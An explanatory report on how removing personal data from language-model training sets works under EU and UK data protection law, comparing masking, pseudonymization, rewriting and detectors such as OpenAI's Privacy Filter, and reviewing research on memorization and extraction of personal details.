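# How removing personal data from training sets changes what language models know and how they behave

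## Why personal data is removed from training sets

Language models are computer programs that generate text, and assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Developers train these models on very large collections of writing, most of it copied from the web, which contain a lot of information about people, such as where they live, who they work for, whether they have stood trial and whether they are ill. Many developers exclude some of this material before training by skipping whole websites, dropping single documents, or blanking out details such as phone numbers in texts they otherwise keep. They do this largely because of data protection law, above all the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires anyone who collects personal data to justify the collection and limit it to what the purpose needs.

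### How personal data gets into a model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short strings of characters such as a common word or part of a rare surname. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives trillions of tokens and predicts each one from those before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers from which the model computes its output, to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. This procedure treats facts and grammar alike. A model trained on many versions of "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" ends up with parameters that favor "Warsaw" after the words before it. The same process can lead it to produce the right digits after a plumber's name and the abbreviation "Tel.", and the model contains no table of people that an engineer could edit to remove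 them.

Pretraining produces a base model, which does little except continue text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. People and other models write sample answers and rate the model's own, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Most of an assistant's habits come from this stage, including when it declines a question and when it answers "I don't know". Many assistants can also search the web while they answer. The results enter the model's input for that conversation only and don't change its parameters, so an assistant with search may report a fact about someone whose data its developer carefully removed from the training set. A closed-book answer comes from the parameters alone, with no document or search result supplied.

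Personal data enters training sets mainly through web text, which is collected by scraping, the automated copying of websites. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body that brings together the EU's national regulators, lists public registers, open-data portals, news outlets, social media, discussion forums and personal blogs as typical targets. Registers contain company directors' addresses, local papers carry court reports, encyclopedias include biographies, and mailing-list archives hold thousands of signatures with phone numbers. The UK regulator has warned that web text may also include passwords and API keys, the codes that give one program access to another, as Poireault reported in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (2026).

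Personal data also enters training sets through users' own conversations. A developer that trains on chats takes in whatever users typed about their health, employers and relatives, unless they opted out. The EDPB's scraping guidelines don't cover an organization's own data, but the GDPR still applies to that data.

### Personal data and PII

Engineers tend to speak of personally identifiable information (PII), meaning details that point to a person directly, such as a name, an email address or a phone number. European law works with the wider notion of personal data. Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), defines it as any information about a living person who is identified or identifiable, and adds that identification may be indirect, through features of someone's physical, economic or social identity. (Marie Curie's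 birthplace is therefore not personal data.)

A developer can remove every item of PII from a training set and still leave a lot of personal data in it. For example, the sentence "The only pharmacist on the island has been off work since her stroke in March" contains no name, number or address, so software that looks for PII would leave it unchanged. But everyone on the island would know who it describes, and a stranger could probably find out with a quick search, so the whole sentence is personal data. Because it concerns her health, it also falls into the GDPR's special categories, which have stricter rules and include data on ethnic origin, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation.

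### What a developer owes the people in a training set

The GDPR still applies to personal data that has been published. A developer that scrapes the sentence about the pharmacist from a public forum collects and stores her data, and needs a lawful basis to do so. Asking millions of strangers for consent is unrealistic, so private companies often rely on legitimate interest, under Article 6(1)(f). The EDPB sets out three conditions that must all hold. The developer or a third party must pursue a legitimate interest, it must need the personal data to pursue that interest, and the interests and fundamental rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. The third condition is called the balancing test.

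Most of the argument is about the balancing test, which depends partly on what people could reasonably expect and what precautions the developer takes. In *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, the law firm Reed Smith interprets the EDPB as accepting that users may expect scraping if a freely accessible platform explicitly tells them it may happen. A developer weakens its case by ignoring robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner lists pages that automated visitors should not access. According to the EDPB, a developer can reduce the risk to individuals by excluding certain kinds of data or sources by default, deleting or anonymizing personal data early, and limiting how readily the model reproduces its training text. Exclusion is therefore both a legal duty in itself and part of the developer's argument that the rest of the collection is lawful.

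The duty is data minimization. As Reed Smith notes, the EDPB does not forbid training on large volumes of text, but the personal data in them must be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary. Necessity is hard to judge for a language model because it could learn English without the sentence about the pharmacist, or almost any other single sentence, but not without all of them. In practice, developers have to decide which kinds of text they can do without, and for that they need to know what a model loses when those texts are removed.

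Developers also have a duty to keep personal data accurate. The EDPB recommends that they scrape from reliable sources, timestamp the data and validate it before training. The timestamp matters because facts about people change. A pharmacist who was off work in April may be back by June, but a model trained on text from April will keep repeating the old information for as long as the developer offers it.

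People whose data is in a training set also have individual rights over it. Under Article 21, anyone may object, on grounds relating to their own situation, to processing based on legitimate interest, and the developer must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. Article 17 gives a right to erasure in certain cases. A developer can comply with both in a dataset it has not yet used, provided it can find the person's data there. Deleting a document after training does not change the model's parameters. In response to the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) consultation *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, developers mostly said that retraining a model to comply with these rights was impractical or impossible, and proposed filtering its output instead. Civil society groups replied that a developer who cannot uphold these rights is acting unlawfully.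 Developers who want to avoid this dispute have good reason to deal with personal data before training.

Special categories of personal data, such as health data, are the hardest case. Article 9 prohibits processing them unless an exception applies, and Jameson observes in *Mind the gap* that none of the exceptions fits model development neatly. Developers also can't know before scraping a forum about an island's shops that it will mention a stroke. The EDPB addresses this problem by drawing on *GC and Others*, a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about search engines. On Jameson's reading, incidental collection may escape the strict prohibition, case by case, if the processing resembles what a search engine does and the developer did not intend the collection, could not easily have known about it beforehand, and takes measures against dissemination. The comparison with a search engine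 seems the weakest part of this approach, because a search engine leads to a page that its owner can still correct or take down, while a trained model does not.

### Whether a trained model contains personal data

The duties described so far concern the training set, and European regulators have disagreed about whether they also apply to the trained model. If the model contains personal data, then storing, copying and publishing it all count as processing under the GDPR, and the pharmacist could ask for her data to be erased from the model's parameters. If it contains none, the developer's duties end when training does and resume only when an assistant receives or outputs information about her.

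Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that language models store no personal data. It reasoned that training breaks text into tokens and retains only statistical relations among them, none of which refers to a particular person. In its view, people can therefore request access to or erasure of data in an assistant's input and output, but not in the model, and unlawful training does not by itself make later use of the model unlawful.

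The EDPB took a stricter position that December in Opinion 28/2024. Under its test, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting that data from the model and the likelihood of queries producing it, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. Regulators must judge this case by case, considering all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use, and may take into account how the developer chose and filtered its sources. The EDPB's position is easier to defend, because researchers have got language models to output real people's contact details word for word, and it is hard to see how those details were not in the model. The opinion also gives developers another reason to exclude personal data, since a model that was never trained on a phone number contains no copy of it that someone could extract.

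### The rules in late 2026

The EDPB adopted its scraping guidelines as a draft on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October. Under the draft, before collecting anything, a developer should consider using synthetic data (artificially generated text) instead of real data, define precise criteria for what it wants, and make an inventory. It should also filter out certain categories of data and avoid websites that by their nature contain them or whose owners clearly oppose scraping. After collection, it can apply syntax-based filters, which recognize an item by its form; Reed Smith gives social security numbers as an example. It can also substitute synthetic data, anonymize the text, or pseudonymize it, which under the GDPR means that nobody can tie the data to a person without additional information kept elsewhere.

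A filter of this kind catches a nine-digit number but misses the pharmacist. The EDPB's lawyers know that such gaps exist. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) credits them with unusual candor for conceding that a developer may not always know what it has collected, and that nobody can currently make a model unlearn something easily. It also criticizes the requirements for not always taking these concessions into account. That criticism is fair, but the difficulty of unlearning also strengthens the case for filtering early.

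In Britain, which kept a close copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU, the ICO reported on 8 October 2026 that ten developers had made or promised changes: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. Stan's *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (2026) reports that the ICO had picked eleven companies by weighing how likely each was to break the rules, how large its share of the UK market was and whether it trained on riskier kinds of data. The ICO paused work on the eleventh, xAI, when it opened a formal investigation into the company's chatbot, Grok.

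The changes include clearer information for the public, better ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher assessment of safeguards. They do not explicitly include removing data from training sets, so the announcement is weak evidence that any of the ten now filters more than before. According to Poireault, the ICO does ask developers for safeguards that "materially reduce risk". DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) reports that the ICO also acknowledges that current training practices make compliance with UK law technically difficult, and that it has raised the problem with the government.

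Ireland's Data Protection Commission has more direct influence than most regulators because many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. Its September 2026 report on supervising AI products from 2021 to 2025 describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which companies bring a product to the regulator before launch and its staff try to influence the design. Advice at that stage can still change what goes into a training set, which a fine after launch cannot do. Engagements over AI rose significantly in that period, partly because of generative AI. The report's observations on the technology include legal basis, the right to object and data minimization.

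The European Commission has proposed changing the law through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, three of which would affect training sets. A note from the Presidency of the Council of the EU, the body in which member states' governments vote, describes two of them. A new Article 88c would name legitimate interest as a ground for processing personal data to develop and operate AI, and another amendment would add an exception to the ban on processing special categories of personal data. The third would change the definition of personal data so that information counts as personal for an organization only if that organization can identify the person with the means it is likely to use. A developer on another continent could then argue that the sentence about the pharmacist is not personal data when the developer holds it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the EDPB and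 the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected that this change goes further than the case law and encourages companies to look for loopholes.

Member states have since rejected the new definition of personal data and would keep the existing one, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They explicitly opposed Article 88c in April, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but the position they announced on 21 October includes a version of it, numbered 88bis (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

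Supporters of the change appeal mainly to legal certainty. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) points out that developers already rely on legitimate interest, but its use for training has been legally contested, and the new article would settle the matter. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), published while member states were still opposed, argued for Article 88c and the exception for special-category data that turns up incidentally in training. That exception would at least address the difficulty with Article 9 directly, whereas the EDPB has to rely on a case about search engines. The Irish minister Helen McEntee, quoted in The Brussels Times's *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), said the agreement would simplify the rulebook while keeping high standards of privacy.

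The privacy group noyb, chaired by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls the same text "digital expropriation". In *AI* (2026), its statement of 23 October, the group argues that Article 88bis presumes that the developer's interest prevails, which makes processing "in the context of AI" lawful more or less automatically. This would cover even people who never used the company's products and things they wrote on social media decades ago. The Council added references to the right to object and to the general duty to take protective measures, but noyb says the references add nothing because both already apply.

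The disagreement is about whether a real balancing test would survive. According to KIberblick's summary, processing under the new article still rests on Article 6(1)(f), which contains the test, but noyb thinks the outcome would be fixed in advance. If noyb is right, developers would lose one of their two legal reasons for excluding personal data, since they would no longer need to exclude it to pass the test. The duties of minimization and accuracy are in a different article and would remain. The new article is not yet law. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and Ströbele Romero found in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) that the camps there were still far apart in October.

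### Four effects to keep apart

Few experiments directly test how filtering out personal data affects a model. Much of the evidence comes from filtering for other purposes, or from small models trained under controlled conditions. It concerns four different things, which discussions of privacy often treat as one.

Recitation is the exact reproduction of a string from the training data, such as the pharmacist's phone number. Knowledge is the ability to answer a question about her, such as where she works, in any wording. Confidence here means how sure the model is of an answer compared with how often such answers are right. Conduct is how the assistant responds to the user, whether with an answer, a refusal, an admission of ignorance or an invention. Any of these can change without the others changing. A model may be unable to produce the phone number but still able to answer questions about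 the stroke. Another may be able to provide both but refuse to discuss either. A model whose training data never mentioned the island may still invent a name when someone asks who its pharmacist is.

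## Ways of keeping personal data out

A model's ability to recite text or answer questions about the pharmacist depends first on what its developer removed from the training set. Developers remove personal data in several ways, which leave very different text behind. Suppose the pharmacy's website has this short biography of her (the name is invented): "Marta Lind has run the island's only pharmacy since 2009. She studied in Uppsala and sings in the church choir. To reorder a prescription, write to marta.lind@example.com." The table shows what the model would be trained on after each method.

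| Operation | What the model receives in training |
|---|---|
| Leaving out the source | Nothing from the pharmacy's website |
| Dropping the document | Nothing from this page, but the site's other pages |
| Removing duplicates | The full biography once, however many sites copied it |
| Masking | "[PRIVATE_PERSON] has run the island's only pharmacy since 2009. She studied in Uppsala and sings in the church choir. To reorder a prescription, write to [PRIVATE_EMAIL]." |
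| Pseudonymization | "Clara Voss has run the island's only pharmacy since 2009. She studied in Uppsala and sings in the church choir. To reorder a prescription, write to clara.voss@example.com." |
| Substituting synthetic text | "The pharmacist on a small island trained on the mainland and takes repeat prescriptions by email." |

Excluding a whole source takes little computation, because software only has to compare a web address with a list. But it can also remove useful text and miss copies on other sites. For example, excluding a pharmacy's website to keep out a biography also removes the pharmacy's opening hours and its advice on hay fever, and leaves in a copy of the biography from the local paper.

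A developer who wants to remove individual documents needs a detector that finds personal details in text. *Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested a widely used commercial detection service on 479 open-source codebases in which experts had marked the personal data. The service finds personal details but doesn't write replacements that fit the text, so developers typically discard the documents it flags. It flagged many codebases that the experts considered clean, so a developer who relied on it would have discarded a lot of usable code.

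Removing duplicates makes the model less likely to reproduce Lind's email address exactly, because the address appears less often in the training set. The biography stays in the set, including Lind's name, job and contact details.

Masking replaces the personal details in a page but keeps the sentences around them. A model can still learn from the masked page what a pharmacist's biography looks like and that contact details tend to follow "write to". It can also learn a good deal about Lind, because the island has only one pharmacy and another page may name the person who runs it.

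Pseudonymization avoids the odd look of masked text. *CuratorKIT* (2026), which describes a tool for preparing post-training data, explains that the tool uses invented values because a tag such as [PERSON] damages a document's structure and lowers the quality of the questions and answers that a model generates from it. The tool uses the same invented name for a person throughout one sample, then chooses a new name for the next so that nobody can link samples through the name. Three separate pages about Lind would therefore appear in the training set as pages about three unrelated people. The method also adds false statements to the training set, since no Clara Voss runs the pharmacy, and the invented name may belong to a real person elsewhere.

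Changing Lind's name would not meet the GDPR's stricter definition of pseudonymization, because islanders could still tell whom the biography describes.

Synthetic text is training material written by a language model. The model may rewrite each real document without the private details or produce new documents on the same subjects. How much information about Lind remains depends on the instructions and on how well the model follows them.

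### What developers document

Filtering training sets for privacy is fairly new. Stanford HAI's *Borrowing from the Law to Filter Training Data for Foundation Models* (2022) reports that Peter Henderson and Mark Krass examined the datasets then in use and found none explicitly filtered for sensitive personal information. They looked for a standard in US courts, which never reveal certain details, such as social security numbers, but decide case by case whether to hide a name. They trained a model on immigration decisions to predict whether a paragraph should use a pseudonym, and it was right 80% of the time.

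Most later filters were much simpler. According to *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026), the people who assemble pretraining datasets have largely ignored personal information, and those who filter it tend to use regular expressions, the kind of syntax-based filter that the EDPB's draft mentions. Regular expressions would find Lind's email address but not her name, which has no particular form. Developers settled for them because running a language model over trillions of tokens cost too much.

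OpenAI (2025) outlined a fuller process in an August 2025 chart of its privacy measures. The company said that it trains mainly on publicly available data and data from partners, and that it takes steps to leave out sources with restricted access and sites that mainly aggregate personal information. It then removes duplicates, partly to lower the chance that a model learns about private individuals, and masks personal details in the remaining data with an internal tool called Privacy Filter. It also increasingly trains on synthetic text from its own models. When it uses ChatGPT conversations, it separates them from user accounts and filters out identifying information. Later, it trains its models to refuse some requests about people, which limits what they reveal but doesn't keep personal data out of the training set.

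The order makes sense because the steps that need little compute come first, which leaves less text for the more compute-intensive detector. But the chart doesn't list the excluded sites, show how much text each step removes or give an error rate. OpenAI said the tool had achieved state-of-the-art precision but gave no number. An outsider can't tell from this whether Lind's biography would have reached the model whole, masked or not at all.

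Apertus, a family of models from Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center, is much easier to check because its developers published their data preparation scripts along with the models. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of openly available text in 1,811 languages. The team filtered out PII and toxic text. If a site had used robots.txt to opt out of AI crawling by January 2025, the team also removed its pages from crawls made before it opted out.

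The next version kept both rules for text and extended the opt-outs to images, so the team had to decide how to treat sites whose wishes nobody had recorded. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that, for a large collection of web pages with images, accepting images only from sites in the team's database of robots.txt files would have lost about 96% of them. Under the rule the team already used for text, which removes sites known to object and keeps the rest, it lost about 2%. Almost all of the difference comes from sites that, as far as the team knew, had neither objected nor agreed. The team noted that it could not apply opt-outs to image datasets that record only where an image was hosted, not the page it came from.

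Opt-outs through robots.txt are weak privacy protection because the site's owner sets them, and the owner is often not the person a page describes. For example, a local newspaper decides whether crawlers may copy its court reports, and the defendants have no say.

### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

OpenAI (2026) released a downloadable version of Privacy Filter, with a model card dated 22 April. The model has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million for each token, so it can run on a laptop. This weakens the old argument that only regular expressions need little enough computing power to use at scale. OpenAI says that it internally uses a version fine-tuned (trained further) on its own examples, so the public scores don't measure the performance of the tool that cleans its own data.

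de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, an updated card from August, explain how it works. OpenAI first pretrained the model in the usual way. Engineers then replaced the part that outputs tokens with one that outputs labels, and let the model use the text on both sides of each token, up to 128 tokens in either direction at each layer. The model now assigns every token in a document a set of probabilities over possible labels in a single pass.

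The labels cover eight categories: private persons, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Each category has four labels, which mark whether a token begins a detail, continues it, ends it or is the whole detail. One more label marks ordinary text, for a total of 33. If "Marta" and "Lind" were one token each, the correct label for "Marta" would be the beginning of a private person's name, and for "Lind" the end. A final step chooses the most probable valid sequence of labels, so no detail can end before it begins. Users can adjust this step to mask more or less text.

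The word "private" in the category names reflects an ambitious goal. OpenAI wants the filter to mask a private individual's contact details but leave a famous scientist's biography alone, so it should mask "Marta Lind" and keep "Marie Curie". A regular expression can't make that distinction, and a language model can make it only partly, because it has only the surrounding text and whatever it retained from pretraining. A page about the mayor of a small town, for example, may give no sign that the mayor is a public figure. The model card lists masking public entities in ambiguous contexts among the known failures. De Bourcy and colleagues also mention an internal version with separate labels for public and private details of the same kind, which treats an official state residence as a public address. The released version lacks these separate labels, and a user who wants a different boundary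 must train it further.

OpenAI's own announcement shows how hard it is to separate personal data from other information. Its example is a work email in which Maya Chen confirms to Jordan that a product will launch on September 18, 2026. The masked version correctly removes both names, the email address and the phone number. It also replaces the launch date with [PRIVATE_DATE], although the model card defines that category as dates that identify a private person, such as a date of birth. It replaces the number of a project file with [ACCOUNT_NUMBER]. OpenAI says it wants models to "learn about the world, not about private individuals", but masking the launch date removes a fact about the world.

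### How many details a filter misses

The usual measures of a detector are recall, the share of true personal details that it catches, and precision, the share of its masks that cover a true detail. On PII-Masking-300k, a collection of artificial texts in six languages, OpenAI reports 98.04% recall and 94.04% precision. For a million true details, this gives:

- missed: 1,000,000 × (1 − 0.9804) = 19,600
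- caught: 1,000,000 − 19,600 = 980,400
- masked wrongly: 980,400 × (1 ÷ 0.9404 − 1) ≈ 62,000

The filter would leave about 19,600 personal details in the text and mask about 62,000 passages that contain no personal details. OpenAI found that some apparent errors came from gaps in the benchmark's labels. Correcting the labels raises precision to 96.79% and lowers the number of wrong masks to about 32,500.

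The calculation somewhat overstates the filter's performance, because the headline scores count tokens rather than whole details. A filter that catches most of the tokens in a street address but misses the house number still scores well, though the number may be the part that matters. De Bourcy and colleagues also give scores by language, which are evidently for whole details, since they average out to the overall whole-detail score. For English, recall is 96.5% and precision is 90.5%. At those rates, a filter run on text containing a million personal details would miss about 35,000 of them and make about 101,000 incorrect masks, although a detail masked with slightly wrong boundaries counts in both figures.

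Web text is probably harder because most web pages contain little PII, while PII benchmarks contain a lot. Suppose that web text has a tenth as many personal details per page as the benchmark, and that the filter makes the same number of mistakes per page of harmless text. To find a million details, the filter would have to process ten times as much text, and it would wrongly mask about 620,000 passages. Precision would fall from 94% to about 61% with no change in the filter. The factor of ten is only an illustration, but at the same error rate, precision falls as personal details become rarer.

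Tests on other material support the same conclusion. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the released version of the filter on 32 datasets and counted a detail as found only if the filter marked exactly where it started and ended. Outside the benchmark family on which OpenAI reported its scores, precision was mostly between 31% and 54% and recall between 70% and 85%. On English financial documents, precision was better but recall was only 49%. On a score that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, the filter averaged 0.78 for email addresses and 0.76 for phone numbers. It did worst on addresses (0.49) and names (0.40), which regular expressions can't find either.

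Some of this gap comes from disagreement about what to mask. On a set of artificial medical consultations, the filter had 32% precision and 82% recall. At those rates, it would miss 182,000 of a million personal details and wrongly mask about 1.7 million other pieces of text. But de Bourcy and colleagues point out that this dataset labels only details about the person asking the question, so a filter loses points for masking the name of that person's doctor, even though a privacy lawyer would approve of masking it. After training on a tenth of the dataset's examples, the filter scored above 96% on that dataset. It can evidently learn a new definition of what to mask quickly, but nobody has written one definition for the whole web.

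Benchmarks can also label too much text as PII. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) used a language model to relabel a newer dataset from the publisher of PII-Masking-300k. In five categories, including passport and credit card numbers, 59% to 86% of the examples marked as PII by either set of labels were marked only by the original set. One of these was the sentence "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", which the dataset lists as containing a passport number although nothing in it suggests a passport. Two other language models checked a sample of the disagreements and agreed with the new labels about 70% of the time. A filter can score better on labels like the original ones by masking any code that looks official, including the part numbers and booking references that are common on the web.

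A filter also misses more when the nearby text gives it fewer clues. In OpenAI's tests on short artificial examples in English, the filter caught 92% of private phone numbers when words such as "my home landline number" came just before them, and 32% when the number stood alone. For addresses, the figures were 41% and 21%. Web pages often list phone numbers in tables, far below the heading that explains them. Some people write email addresses with "[dot]" in place of the dot to avoid spam. The filter caught nearly all email and web addresses disguised in this way, but at 56% precision. Its errors also vary between languages and types of name, so it removes more of some groups' data than others'.

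### What over-masking destroys

Masking can miss a personal detail, which is a privacy problem, or hide something by mistake, which removes information the model could have learned. The closest large study of that loss tested masked prompts, not masked training data. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) replaced names, places, sums of money and similar items in 6,210 questions from eleven benchmarks with numbered tags, so that every "London" in a text became the same location tag. They gave the original and masked questions to five language models and put the original words back into the answers before scoring them.

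Most scores fell by a few points, but GPT-4o mini dropped from 0.80 to 0.32 on a test that requires models to find answers in supplied documents. The best models tended to lose the most. Qwen2.5-72B fell by 6.9 percentage points on average, while the weakest model, Teuken-7B, fell by 2.3. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, most models improved, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.70 to 0.78. The researchers suggest that names in those questions prompt false associations.

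The tool also masked words that had nothing to do with privacy. In a question about what causes a solar eclipse, it replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with location tags. A model that had answered the original question correctly then chose the option in which the Earth's shadow falls on the Sun, because the tags hid what made that option absurd. A training set masked with this tool would lose the same kind of information about astronomy.

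The kind of placeholder made a large difference. On a test of multi-step reasoning about stories and puzzles, GPT-4o mini scored 0.73 with the original text, 0.70 with numbered tags, 0.58 with plain category labels such as [CITY], and 0.52 with one uniform marker. Telling the model that the text had been anonymized did not help. Privacy Filter uses plain category labels by default. In OpenAI's example email, Jordan and Maya Chen both become [PRIVATE_PERSON], and nothing in the text shows that they are two people.

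These results show how much information masking removes from a text, not how much a model loses by training on masked text, since the model might learn the same facts from other documents. Deußer and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a Swedish clinical model performed almost as well after training on pseudonymized records, but clinical tasks rarely depend on who the patient is.

Jiang and colleagues did test the effect of redaction on training, on a small scale. They had a model invent 10,000 companies, each with a current chief executive, whose name counted as public, and an incoming one, whose name counted as private. They fine-tuned small versions of Google's Gemini on questions and answers about the companies. The model trained on the raw text answered 32% of public questions and 26% of private ones correctly. When the commercial detection service had redacted the training text,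 both figures were zero. The service had removed every personal name, so the model could not learn even who currently ran a company. Because the companies were fictional, no other document could supply the missing names. The loss would be smaller for a real company with a long public record, but the experiment is fairly realistic for a small firm that only one page mentions.

Masking could also lead a model to write placeholders in its answers. When Deußer and colleagues masked "Europe" in a question about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, one model replied that the country was "COUNTRY NAME", in angle brackets, a made-up placeholder that was not in the tagging scheme. The masked prompt caused this reply, but masked training data could cause the same behavior more directly. If [PRIVATE_EMAIL] follows "write to" often enough in the training data, the model should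 learn to write it there, but how often this happens in practice is an open question.

Developers can keep a model from learning to produce the placeholders that replace personal data. One way would be to adapt Goldfish, a training method the Apertus team used to make exact recitation harder. In Goldfish, the model receives the whole text, but training ignores its predictions for some of the tokens. A developer could have training ignore the predictions for placeholders, so that the model would read them without learning to produce them. Pseudonymization avoids the problem by using invented names instead of placeholders, but it teaches the model false claims, such as that Clara Voss runs the pharmacy.

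### Rewriting instead of masking

The most closely studied alternative is to have a capable language model rewrite each document. Jiang and colleagues told Gemini to remove private information and keep the rest. In the experiment with invented companies, a model trained on the rewritten text answered 25% of the public questions and none of the private ones, so rewriting kept most of the public information that redaction had destroyed. In their test on more than 20,000 sentences with 108 kinds of PII, rewriting had 99% recall and 80% precision, compared with 53% and 52% for the detection service. Gemini had also generated these sentences, which may have made them easier for it to handle.

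Rewriting takes far more computation than detection. The researchers estimate that in the worst case it takes about a third of the computation needed to train a model on the same data, although a developer can reuse the rewritten data for later models. A small model they trained on 10,000 examples did better at the task than the large one, so the computation needed may fall considerably.

Language models also have difficulty removing everything sensitive while keeping everything else. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) splits 514 real emails and essays into 8,053 statements that a reader could infer from them, and marks those that violate a given confidentiality policy. Across eleven models, masking words removed only 36% to 52% of the sensitive statements. Rewriting removed more, but also took out more harmless content. The most thorough attempt, two rounds of rewriting by GPT-5 mini,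 removed 81% of the sensitive statements but kept only 38% of the others. Most of the texts came from companies and government, and many of the policies protect business secrets, so the exact figures may not carry over to personal data. But the difficulty is the same as with the sentence about the pharmacist's stroke, which contains nothing to mask.

Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, tested this difficulty in training. Several of the researchers work at OpenAI, whose Privacy Filter was one of the methods they compared. They generated 5,000 artificial medical records and added 100 more, each ending with an invented medicine name that appeared nowhere else. They repeated these records up to 64 times and fine-tuned two open models on the result. Then they measured how readily each model produced the medicine's name when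 continuing the record or answering a question about the patient.

Privacy Filter removed names, phone numbers and addresses but left the medicines, which fit none of its eight categories. Models trained on the filtered records revealed the medicines about as readily as models trained on the raw ones. Paraphrasing the records with a language model protected privacy better. The best balance between privacy and performance came from instructing that model to replace any rare detail that might identify a patient with a plausible invented one, which only slightly reduced the trained models' ability to predict new medical records.

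The invented details can be medically wrong. In one example, the rewriting model replaced the made-up medicine with imatinib, a leukemia drug, in the record of a patient with high blood pressure and tooth decay. A model trained on many such records could learn false connections between drugs and diseases. Inspecting the text may not reveal these problems. When the researchers had another language model grade the rewritten records, its privacy grades closely matched what the trained models later revealed. But the rewrites it graded higher for quality tended to produce models that were worse at predicting medical records.

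## Memorization of personal details

Masking every copy of a person's email address before training removes the most obvious way for a model to output it. But filters miss some details, and some people ask for removal only after a model has been trained. So it matters how often models reproduce the details that remain in the training set, and how removing other details affects this. Most of the evidence comes from models trained without thorough privacy filtering, or from small experiments in which researchers added and removed email addresses. None of it comes from comparing versions of a large commercial model trained with and without filtering.

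### Two tests for memorization

Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce a string from its training data exactly, and extraction means getting the model to output that string. Whether extraction succeeds depends on the prompt, and *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) uses two tests. For discoverable memorization, researchers give the model the exact text that preceded the string in training and check whether it continues with the string. To test for Lind's address, they would give it her biography up to the words "write to". For extractable memorization, they use prompts unrelated to the target, such as random snippets of web pages, and search the output for strings from the training data.

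The test for discoverable memorization finds more strings because it prompts the model with the original text, which is a strong hint. But anyone who can run it on Lind's address probably already has the page, and therefore the address. An extractable address is more worrying because the model can give it to a user who was not looking for it.

Both tests depend on the probability that the model assigns to the whole string. This is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from all the text before it. If an address has eight tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the whole address has a probability of 0.9⁸, or about 43%. At 0.5 per token, it falls to 0.4%. Researchers often use greedy decoding, which always outputs the most probable next token, so that a prompt gives the same result every time.

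A model may continue a passage correctly by guessing rather than from memory. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore run the same test on similar text that the model can't have seen, and count a string as memorized only if its probability is higher than unseen text would explain. They tested OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. Given 50 tokens of a passage, the model continued the next ten exactly in 7.54% of the older passages and about 1.84% of the newer ones, so guessing could explain about a quarter of the apparent memorization. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so guessing explained very little. Email addresses and phone numbers are usually closer to ten tokens than to fifty, so correct guesses are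 a serious problem when testing whether a model has memorized personal details.

A model can also hold traces of a text that no realistic number of prompts would bring out. Judged by comparison with a newer book by the same author, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but Cooper and colleagues calculated that only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. The smaller figure seems more relevant to a regulator applying the EDPB's test, which depends on how likely extraction is.

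### Addresses a model can guess

Many employers give staff addresses like firstname.lastname@company.com. A model that never saw an employee's address could work it out from her name and a colleague's address. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tried to separate such guesses from memorization. They measured the longest run of characters shared by the prompt and the target detail, as a fraction of the detail's length. A score near 1 means that the model could copy almost the whole detail from the prompt, and a score near 0 means that the prompt contains almost none of it.

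They tested three models trained on a public collection of web text in many languages. Given the 100 tokens before each detail, the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, reproduced 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers across 32 languages. The average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong, and it reproduced almost no addresses with an overlap below 0.5. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two.

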